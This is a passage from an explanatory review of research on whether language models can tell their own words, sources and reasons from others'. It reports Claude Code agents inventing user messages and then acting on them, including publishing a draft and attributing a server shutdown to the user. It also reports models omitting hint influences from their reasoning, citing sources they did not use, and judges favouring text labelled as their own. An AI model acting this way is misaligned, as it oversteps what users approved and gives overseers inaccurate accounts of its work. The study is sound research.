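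Ackerman and Panickssery also found a pattern of numbers in the model's internal activity, called a direction, that was on average slightly stronger for texts the model had written. Adding enough of this pattern while the model was answering made it claim every text as its own, and subtracting the pattern made it deny writing any of them. Removing the pattern altogether reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model seems to rely on it.

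The base version of Llama also showed more of this pattern for the chat model's texts, but its answers were at chance and unrelated to the pattern. Even in the chat model, the pattern correlated only weakly with the answers, at about 0.11 to 0.14. The pattern was strongest for cheerful, conversational texts, so it may represent the style of a helpful chatbot more than the chat model's own authorship.

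Outside programs can read such signals much more accurately than the models report them. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of four models with between one and eight billion weights. Even when the models processed a news summary without the original article, the classifier would rank a model's own summary as more likely to be its own than a human-written one at least 98.6% of the time.

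This is weaker evidence of self-recognition than it sounds. The model's text was compared only with human writing, so the classifier may have detected AI text in general. Sun and colleagues' classifier did very well from the words alone, and a model's internal activity inevitably contains information about the words it is reading. A successful classifier doesn't show that the model itself uses that information.

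It would be more telling if a model behaved differently when reading its own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a difference in the uncertainty of its predictions. They measured this as entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, about 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely, and about 2.30 nats when ten are.

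Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion weights answered the same 20 prompts. G. and Lindsey then measured each model's entropy as it read all five models' answers. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model wrote more predictable text, all five should have had the lowest entropy on that model's answers.

The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A gap that large means that a model has roughly 10% to 50% more plausible options for each next token when reading another model's text than when reading its own. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such gap, so post-training seems to create it.

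G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but a model could show the effect without representing anything like "I wrote this". Its own text consists mostly of words it gave a high probability, and the researchers found that unsurprising words tend to make the next prediction more certain. The models also read the answers without being asked who had written them. When they asked Llama whether someone had prefilled its reply, its answer relied on a different mechanism from the one behind the entropy effect.

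In a follow-up, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 85% to 88% that it had written its own summaries, and close to zero that it had written human ones. It also gave near-zero probabilities for famous human-written passages, such as the Declaration of Independence. These passages have very low entropy for the model because it has memorised them, so it was not simply claiming any text it found easy to predict.

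However, the model was recognising something broader than its own output. It also identified summaries by its base version and other chat models as its own, and it often identified text it had written in character as not its own. When G. had the same model write summaries as a librarian, it later identified them as its own with a probability of 89%, compared with 5% for summaries it had written as a pirate.

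Telling the model to judge as a particular character changed its answers again. When playing the pirate, it claimed the pirate's summaries and also a dragon's, the latter with a probability of 97%, but when playing the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 30%. The same weights had produced all of these texts, so the model was judging whether a text fitted the character it was playing. A test of literal authorship would count many of those answers as wrong. The experiment used one model and about 30 summaries per condition.

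### Does a model favour text that it recognises?

Self-recognition matters partly because companies often use language models to grade models' answers, and a model that recognised its own answer might favour it. Panickssery and colleagues found that training that improved recognition also increased a model's preference for its own summaries, roughly linearly. They suspected that recognition caused the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation did not prove it.

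A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that counting how often a model votes for itself can't separate the two. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative. They replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from another model and checked whether the judge still voted for the poor answer.

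On average, the judges voted for the substitutes nearly as often as for their own poor answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries more than their own. Some real bias remained on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points more than other models'.

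Telling a model that it wrote something has a clearer effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then rated one another's choices. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

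They then labelled each set either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "your own selection" label raised scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale compared with the other label, whoever had made the selection. Lehr and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4o's preferences followed whatever name its prompt assigned it.

Training a model to recognise its own text can also make it favour its own answers. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, to identify its own text in pairs. When it later ranked answers from several models, it placed its own 0.76 ranks higher on average than before the training. When they instead trained it to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 ranks higher. However, Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of seven versions of the training.

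## Telling its own words from the user's within a conversation

Within a conversation, the context records who sent each message, so a model can tell what it wrote without recognising its own style. Models still make mistakes about who said what. These can be more serious than a wrong guess about who wrote a pasted essay, because an assistant that mistakes its own suggestion for the user's instruction may act on it.

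### How a conversation records its speakers

A chat app displays separate messages, but the model receives the whole conversation as one stream of tokens. Software joins the messages using formatting rules called a chat template. In a typical template, each message begins with a marker and the sender's role, such as "user", "assistant" or "tool", and ends with another marker. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), the markers are special tokens that only the template can insert. If a user types the same characters, the software turns them into ordinary tokens.

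A model could therefore tell who sent any message by reading the role beside the last real marker before it. Edelman and colleagues found that models don't do this reliably, and also judge by a message's style and content and by formatting that resembles a marker. In ordinary training data, these cues nearly always agree with the real markers, since a short request usually comes from a user and a block of structured data from a tool. A model that goes by style will therefore do about as well in training as one that reads the markers, and the two will differ only when the cues conflict.

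In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same short, neutral text in an assistant, user or system message at the start of a conversation to isolate the effect of the markers. They then asked the model whether the message came from itself, the user or the system. The model hadn't necessarily written the text, so the test measured whether it followed the markers, not whether it recognised its own writing.

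Only seven of 25 open models met the low bar of answering "you" at least ten percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for the rest. Conversations don't usually start with an assistant message, so the researchers also tried a more natural order in which the text answered a user's request. Five of 17 models passed that version.

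In 13 of the 25 models, the internal activity on a text in an assistant message was clearly distinct from the activity on the same text in a user or system message. All seven models that passed were among these 13, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time if the two properties were unrelated.

Li and colleagues then edited this part of the activity in six models. When they replaced the values for an assistant message with those the model computes for the same text in a user message, the rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own, though its effect ranged from slight to complete. The models could still report the last number in the message, so the edits hadn't stopped them from reading it.

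The same edits also affected a game that involved no questions about authorship. In one message, the writer claimed to have chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if that message was in the assistant's turn and make a guess if it was in the user's. Among the models that could play the game properly, the edits changed who acted as the one with the secret number only in the expected direction. The internal signal therefore seems to affect behaviour as well as answers about authorship.

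Some of that signal comes from incidental formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When the researchers left the block out, the probability of a correct "you" fell from 79% to 10%, although the word "assistant" was still there. With reasoning turned on, the model still attributed 63% of its messages to itself. Training must matter too, because Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture but lacks the signal.

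### Words the user supplied and words the model chose

Ranjan and colleagues adapted a laboratory test of human reality monitoring for six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, which they tested at 12 and 27 billion weights, each in a standard form and a form trained to run at lower numerical precision. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

Each model worked through pairs of related words. Sometimes the user's message contained a complete pair, perhaps "bed" and "pillow", and the model copied out the second word. At other times the message gave only the first word and the model supplied a second. The model also rated how closely the words were related. It then judged whether the second word was "external" or "internal" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

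This is harder than reading a label because the model writes the second word in both cases. If the user supplied the word, it also appears in the user's earlier message, so the model has to check that message to answer correctly.

The researchers arranged the conversation in three ways. In the simplest, the model completed every step in one reply. In the second, it completed them in successive turns, so the question about source came shortly after the word. In the third, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about source.

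When tested immediately, all six models identified their own words every time. But a model that always answered "internal" would also get a perfect score on its own words, and some models tended to give that answer. When Gemma 3 12B took the steps in separate turns, it correctly identified 47.9% of supplied words and mislabeled about half as its own. Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 94.4% of supplied words when it took all the steps in one reply and 100% when it took them in separate turns.

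Some errors began with copying. When Gemma 3 12B did all the steps in a single reply, it wrote down the wrong word for 63.2% of supplied pairs. A model that replaces the user's word with another has arguably generated that word, so "internal" isn't clearly the wrong answer. Separating the steps cut its copying errors to 10.4%, but its accuracy in judging the source of correctly copied words fell from 100% to 53.5%.

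The delayed test reversed the pattern, with the models doing better on supplied words than on their own. In half of the runs, the researchers also gave the model feedback at the start of the next message on whether its last answer had been correct. The table pools all six models and both list lengths. It counts "external" as the target, so a negative *c* means a tendency to say that the user supplied the word.

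| Delayed test | Supplied words identified | Own words identified | Average | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.34% | 38.46% | 57.4% | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| With feedback | 56.50% | 56.68% | 56.6% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The last two columns follow from the percentages. Without feedback, the hit rate is 76.34%. The false alarm rate is the share of their own words that the models called external, which is 100% − 38.46% = 61.54%. This gives:

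d′ = z(0.7634) − z(0.6154) ≈ 0.717 − 0.294 ≈ 0.42

c = −½[z(0.7634) + z(0.6154)] ≈ −½(0.717 + 0.294) ≈ −0.51

With feedback, the hit rate is 56.50% and the false alarm rate is 43.32%:

d′ = z(0.5650) − z(0.4332) ≈ 0.164 + 0.168 ≈ 0.33

c = −½[z(0.5650) + z(0.4332)] ≈ −½(0.164 − 0.168) ≈ 0.00

With feedback, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on the models' own words but fell by 20 points on supplied words. The models stopped favouring "external" without getting better at telling the two sources apart. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that feedback did more than change which answer the models favoured, but the pooled figures don't support this.

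Pooling also hides large differences between models, so these values don't describe a typical model. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each run, treating "internal" as the target, which reverses the sign of *c* but leaves d′ unchanged. Without feedback, most models had a d′ near zero, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.01 on the shorter lists and 1.62 on the longer ones. If Llama had no bias, it alone would account for roughly 10 of the 15 percentage points by which the pooled hit rate exceeds the false alarm rate.

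The 27-billion-parameter Gemma trained for lower precision had the opposite problem. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback, it attributed all its own words to the user. Its accuracy on the user's words is therefore little evidence that it could tell the two sources apart.

With feedback, Llama's d′ on the shorter lists rose to 2.28, but Gemma 3 12B's became −0.95. A negative value means the model called its own words external more often than it did the user's. A model needs some information about the source to be wrong this consistently, so Gemma wasn't guessing. An unbiased judge with this d′ would be right about 32% of the time, and reversing its answers would raise that to about 68%. The researchers don't know why feedback had this effect.

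In the immediate tests, the models were generally more confident when they were correct. After the delay, their confidence was no guide to which answers were right. Average confidence in right and wrong answers from the same run differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale, because a weak positive relationship without feedback offset an equally weak negative one with feedback. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

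On the shorter lists with feedback, Llama tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. This was mainly because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word. For supplied words alone, its confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without.

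People who took a closely related test also tended to say they had perceived words they had only imagined, and they were as certain about their wrong answers on imagined words as about their right ones. The resemblance to the models may be superficial. When a related word comes to mind easily, people remember little of the effort of producing it. The models could presumably reread their earlier turns, and their accuracy barely depended on how closely the words were related.

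However, the models may not have received every earlier turn, because the researchers left the context length at their software's default setting. If the software dropped the beginning of longer conversations, some of the errors would come from missing text rather than from mistaking who said what.

The results may also be weak evidence about current commercial models. The six models come from two older families, and single words contain few of the clues that a full message would. The test offered only "external" and "internal" as answers, although supplied words appeared in both speakers' turns. An option for "both" might have helped, as a similar option did in Lindsay and Johnson's experiment with people. The experiment needs repeating with newer models and whole sentences.

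### Disowning words that someone else inserted

Markers can't reveal a prefill, because they label the inserted words as the assistant's. A model can detect those words only from other signs, such as an unusual style or a mismatch with what it was about to write.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the second kind of comparison. Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the model typically answered that it was an accident.

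Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the original sentence, before the inserted answer. The model now often accepted the word as intended. It also made up reasons for thinking of bread, much as people in choice blindness experiments justified choices they had not made.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect. The matching pattern didn't have it either when Lindsey added it after the inserted answer, during the follow-up question. The text of the conversation was the same in every condition, so if the model had judged only by rereading the text and working out what it would have said, changing its earlier activity should have made no difference. It seems to have checked the word against something it had computed before the answer began.

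"Intention" may be too strong a word for that earlier activity. Adding the pattern for bread could instead have made the sentence seem related to bread, making "bread" a reasonable answer even though the model hadn't planned to say it. The model could still copy out the sentence accurately, so the edit hadn't replaced the text, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and several older Claude models more weakly.

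A follow-up by G. and Lindsey used activity from real prompts. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and matching specific ones, such as describing haggis. The model usually settled on a topic for an open request before writing its first word. They then asked it whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

The researchers could change the model's verdict by replacing its stored activity on the user's request. When the model had freely chosen another food, swapping in the activity from the haggis request could make it report a prefill that had never happened. They produced this false alarm in all eight subject areas they tried, from food to philosophers. They also inserted an opening about haggis after the open request. The model correctly flagged the insertion, but accepted it as its own once they swapped in the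 activity from the haggis request.

They tested this second swap in the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection. The probability of reporting a prefill fell from between 56% and 99% to below 1% in four areas and 16% in the fifth. The swaps worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave a verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with its earlier activity only when asked, rather than keeping track of authorship as it writes.

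This kind of check can't detect an inserted word if the model would have written the same word. In everyday use, inserted text may also be plausible enough to go undetected.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often leading models notice more realistic insertions. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept those on which each model gave the same answer across seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the option the model didn't prefer. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was placed, and never disowned untampered text.

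Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms in this test, so a "not me" answer was strong evidence that the text had been inserted. A "me" answer was weak evidence, since the model also gave it for most of the inserted text. Better prompting helped a great deal, and with the most effective method the model detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

Opus 4.5 sometimes returned to its usual preference without reporting an insertion, including in 28% of cases where the researchers inserted a complete earlier answer. It may have detected something it didn't report, or just preferred the other option. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they departed from it.

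On longer records of coding work, the models' answers depended heavily on features other than authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

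Yet Opus 4.6 did best of 14 models in a separate test with ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues asked how likely it was that someone had tampered with a message, and Opus 4.6 gave a replaced message a higher probability than an original one about 80% of the time. The tests used different material, but the contrast is another reason to measure bias and sensitivity separately. When the researchers only asked models to continue these conversations, the models almost never mentioned the replaced messages.

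### When an assistant credits its own words to the user

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have reported the opposite mistake, in which the model treats its own words as the user's. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking it for the five worst errors in a draft article. It found five typos, wrote that they were all intentional, and added "Please deploy." It then published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

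In another conversation, Claude Code asked whether it should continue a search for flights, then answered as if it were Dwyer, thanking Claude and saying that Dwyer would check the remaining routes manually. Three months later, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected similar cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to shut down a server and later insisted that the user had given it.

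Young's *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* reports the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 while they monitored training runs without supervision. The models wrote messages that began with the label "Human", then followed the instructions in them. A commenter on the post had seen Opus 4.6 approve its own request to save changes to a project. When the commenter objected, the model agreed that the commenter hadn't written the approval. This is weak evidence that the model could tell its own words from the user's, because the commenter had just told it.

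These reports show that the mistake happens, but not how often. People mostly notice it when the invented message causes trouble, and nobody has counted the conversations in which it doesn't occur. After Dwyer's second article, readers reported similar behaviour in other products, including ChatGPT. Some had seen it mainly when a conversation was nearly as long as the model could read.

The cause is also uncertain. Dwyer initially blamed the software around the model for labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's. If so, "that was your message" accurately reflected a mislabelled record. Young's examples better fit an error by the model, which wrote the "Human" label itself. A chatbot normally stops at the end of its own turn. If it carries on, it may write the user's next message and then respond to it.

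Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by checking which marker comes before the disputed words in the token stream. Users normally see only the app's display, so they can't tell from the model's confident answer about who spoke whether the model misread the record or the record was wrong.

Even a correctly labelled record may omit some of the model's own words. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Young quotes, older Opus and Sonnet models and all Haiku models lose their written reasoning from earlier turns, while Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later versions of those two tiers keep it by default. After quick tests, Young suspected that Claude Code removes it even for newer models. A model that has lost its reasoning can't look up whether it thought of an idea before the user suggested it.

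## Naming the source of a fact, a citation or an idea

A model can't look up the source of a fact it learned in training, because training doesn't record which document a fact came from. This differs from a conversation, where the model can check who wrote each message, though it sometimes misreads the record.

In pretraining, a program measures how badly the model predicted a batch of text from many documents, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve those predictions. In its simplest form, each adjustment is:

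new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient over the batch

The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, each showing how the prediction error would change if that weight increased slightly. Training averages the gradients from all the documents in a batch before adjusting the weights, and later batches adjust the same weights again. Identifying the documents from the finished weights is like working out someone's individual deposits from their bank balance.

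A model can still often name a reasonable source, because people write about where facts come from. If hundreds of web pages credit a city's population figure to the 2020 census, the model learns to mention the census alongside the figure, even if the census was never in its training text. That answer helps a reader check the figure, but it doesn't show where the model learned it.

A fact in the context is much easier to trace. Anyone can find the sentence that contains it, and a researcher can change that sentence, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes. Many products therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the context. The model then writes an answer with a numbered citation after each claim.

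### Three properties of a citation

Ideally, the cited source exists, it supports the claim, and the model used it to produce the claim. A reader can open the link to check that the source exists and read the page to check that it supports the claim, but can't see whether the model used it.

A model may cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which some agents gather material and another writes the report. One agent invented a scheduling feature for a Google cloud service, including commands, and cited the service's real documentation, which contained no such commands. In another case, unsupported statistics passed from one agent's notes into the final report along with their citation. Because the report matched the notes, the researchers found the mistake only when they compared the notes with the cited source.

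The third property can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose a shop gives its chatbot the shop's policy page, which allows customers 30 days to return goods. The chatbot answers "30 days" because many shops offer that, then cites the page. The page exists and supports the answer, but the chatbot didn't use it. Nobody would notice until the shop cut the period to 14 days and the chatbot kept answering "30 days" and citing the page.

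*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model also relied on that source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can write the same text whether it took a fact from a document or from memory. An ordinary answer therefore can't show whether its citations are faithful.

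### Citations added after the answer

Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for citing a source that fits an answer the model had already reached. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Models usually put the citation at the end of a sentence, so they choose it after writing the claim. This makes post-rationalization easy but doesn't prove it happened, since the model could read the passages before it wrote anything.

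Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated Wallat and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model. They gave the model five passages and a question, took four words from its answer, and added them to a passage it had not cited. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

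Across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims (about 13%). For passages from the wider web, the rate was 2.9%. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers, did no better. The test could detect a change of about seven percentage points in either direction.

Khan and Bhuyan also show that such a test can easily exaggerate the problem. When they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage again 79% to 90% of the time, but it did so 100% of the time without the added words. Wallat and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline of this kind, so their 57% may overstate the effect.

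The four added words can contain most of the answer, so a model that cites the altered passage may have read them there. The test is good evidence that matching words make a model more likely to cite a passage, but weaker evidence about which passage the original answer came from.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the facts instead. When an answer contained a value, such as a date, that also appeared in the passages, they replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. They counted the new answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. The table shows the results for six models from 2024.

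| Model | Answers from memory | Of those, share with a citation | Share of answers from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a source about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence of where the answer came from.

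The rates themselves are less certain. Qwen2.5 7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The size of the change can't have affected where the first answer came from, so the test partly measures how readily a model accepts an implausible date. It can also miss reliance on memory. The passages and the model's memory agreed before the change, so a model that later switched to the false date may still have drawn on memory for its first answer.

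In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer. It reported both the date in the passage and the date it remembered, and objected that the passage seemed wrong. A reader can then see that the passage and the model's memory disagree. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20%.

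Companies often check citations with a program that judges whether a passage supports a claim. In this test, such a program couldn't tell answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, because a model that picks a citation to fit its answer will pick one that agrees with it. That explains why the check would fail on ordinary answers, but it doesn't fit their altered passages. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the passages cited for answers from memory contained the date in the answer, so searching for the date would have caught every such answer. The program seems to have failed here mainly because it couldn't detect a wrong date.

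Another approach, which *ProvenAI* (2026) uses, is to remove a source and see whether the answer or its citations change. But if two passages contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing. If the model also remembers the fact, even removing both may change nothing.

Abbas and colleagues got their best results by comparing how probable the disputed value was with and without the passages. On average, this measure ranked a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen answer from the passages 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. That isn't accurate enough for everyday use. If the scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, a detector that catches 72% of answers from memory also flags 28% of the others. When only 8% of answers come from memory, fewer than one in five flagged answers is from memory. The measure also mainly shows whether the model already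 knew the fact, and a model can take a fact from the passages even if it already knew it.

### Tracing a fact to the training text

Developers can make facts in the weights easier to trace by labelling the training text. Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave every pretraining document a unique identifier. After pretraining, they trained the model on example questions whose answers included the source document's identifier. They used only some of the documents for these examples, because covering all of them would take a lot of work. They then tested whether the model could name the other documents as sources, having seen them only in pretraining.

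The identifier still comes from the weights, so the model can get it wrong. But it points to one document, which anyone with access to the training text can read. If thousands of documents contain the same fact, a correct identifier shows only that the named document contains it. A developer has to add the identifiers before pretraining, so the method doesn't work for existing models.

The other method searches the training text instead of asking the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool of the same name that finds long runs of words in the training text that also appear in a model's answer, then ranks the documents that contain them. The search uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it. As with a printed dictionary, each look-up can halve the part left to search, so finding a phrase among four trillion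 tokens takes about 42 steps. Outsiders can use this method only on fully open models such as OLMo, whose developers publish the training text.

Because OLMoTrace looks for exact matches, small changes to a text can hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely included a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the matching text, and the tool's score for ranking the true source was about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's. A paraphrase or translation would presumably cause the same problem, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that a document had no influence.

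A match proves that the words were in the training text, but not that the document caused the model to write them. "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" probably appears in thousands of documents, and leaving out any one of them would not change what the model writes. A match with a long, unusual passage that appears in only one document is much stronger evidence, because the model is unlikely to have produced it by chance. Training the model again without the document, to see whether the answer changed, would test this directly, but it is far too expensive for a large model.

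### Who had the idea first?

Ideas are harder to trace than facts or phrases, because people can reach the same idea independently and describe it in different words. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced on 23 September that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours and found repeated stretches of DNA near a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists adapted to edit genes. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), scientists already knew the enzyme, but Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern around it. The system's function was still unknown.

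A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre told *The New York Times* that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published its findings. He said the team had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. He worried that Anthropic had used that information to train later models.

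In the CNN story *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) quotes Mestre as calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

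The overlap alone doesn't show that the idea came from Copenhagen. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times* that "Many of us know about these systems", which makes an independent discovery more plausible. Asking Claude wouldn't settle the question, because it could sincerely deny learning the idea from Mestre's drafts even if Anthropic had trained it on them.

The dispute therefore depended on Anthropic's records and its policy on user data. The company's statement is direct evidence about training, but Anthropic is an interested party. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of an article in *Science*, explains that a ban on training still allows other uses of the data. For example, a company could analyse many conversations together and notice which problems scientists were close to solving.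 The article presents this as a possible risk, without evidence that it happened here.

Whether people guided the agents, as Mestre suspects, is a separate question that should be easier to settle. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to the announcement, the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The accompanying technical report says that the agents' search ran without human intervention, but that in a second phase "the authors directed the analysis". The initial prompt and the agents' transcripts would show how much of the idea came from people.

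Brown and Murphy could show that people unknowingly plagiarised one another only because they had a record of who had said what. Research POP notes that scientists can keep their own records of when they developed an idea, outside the AI company's platform. Such records could show that the Copenhagen team had the idea first, but not whether the idea reached the model that Anthropic used.

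## Reporting reasons and internal states

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model could plausibly have evidence that nobody else has. The software that runs the model stores some of the numbers it computes for each token and reuses them for every later token, so traces of how the model reached its answer still exist when it writes an explanation. Researchers disagree about whether models' explanations draw on those traces.

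### Explanations that describe a different method

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model combined two parallel calculations to get 95. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

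The model probably learned to add because that helped it predict sums in its training text, and learned to explain addition separately, from people's written descriptions of how they add. Ordinary training doesn't check whether the explanation matches how the model adds. The tracing method uses a simplified stand-in for the model, so it may miss parts of the computation. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model's description of how it produced a piece of creative writing isn't a valid example of introspection either.

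Models also leave out influences on their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models a series of example questions in which the correct answer always came first. The models then tended to choose the first option but gave other reasons for their choices, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when they chose stockings.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers might be more trustworthy, because the answer can depend on it. Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer, then ask again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint:

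acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Later results are better but vary by model and type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that 12 models, most of them newer, acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of such cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that relied on social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, than hints that involved breaking rules.

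Most models also mentioned the hint much less often in the final answer than in the reasoning before it. Even DeepSeek-R1, one of the two most consistent models, mentioned it in 95.5% of its reasoning but 72.5% of its answers. Someone who sees only the answer may therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

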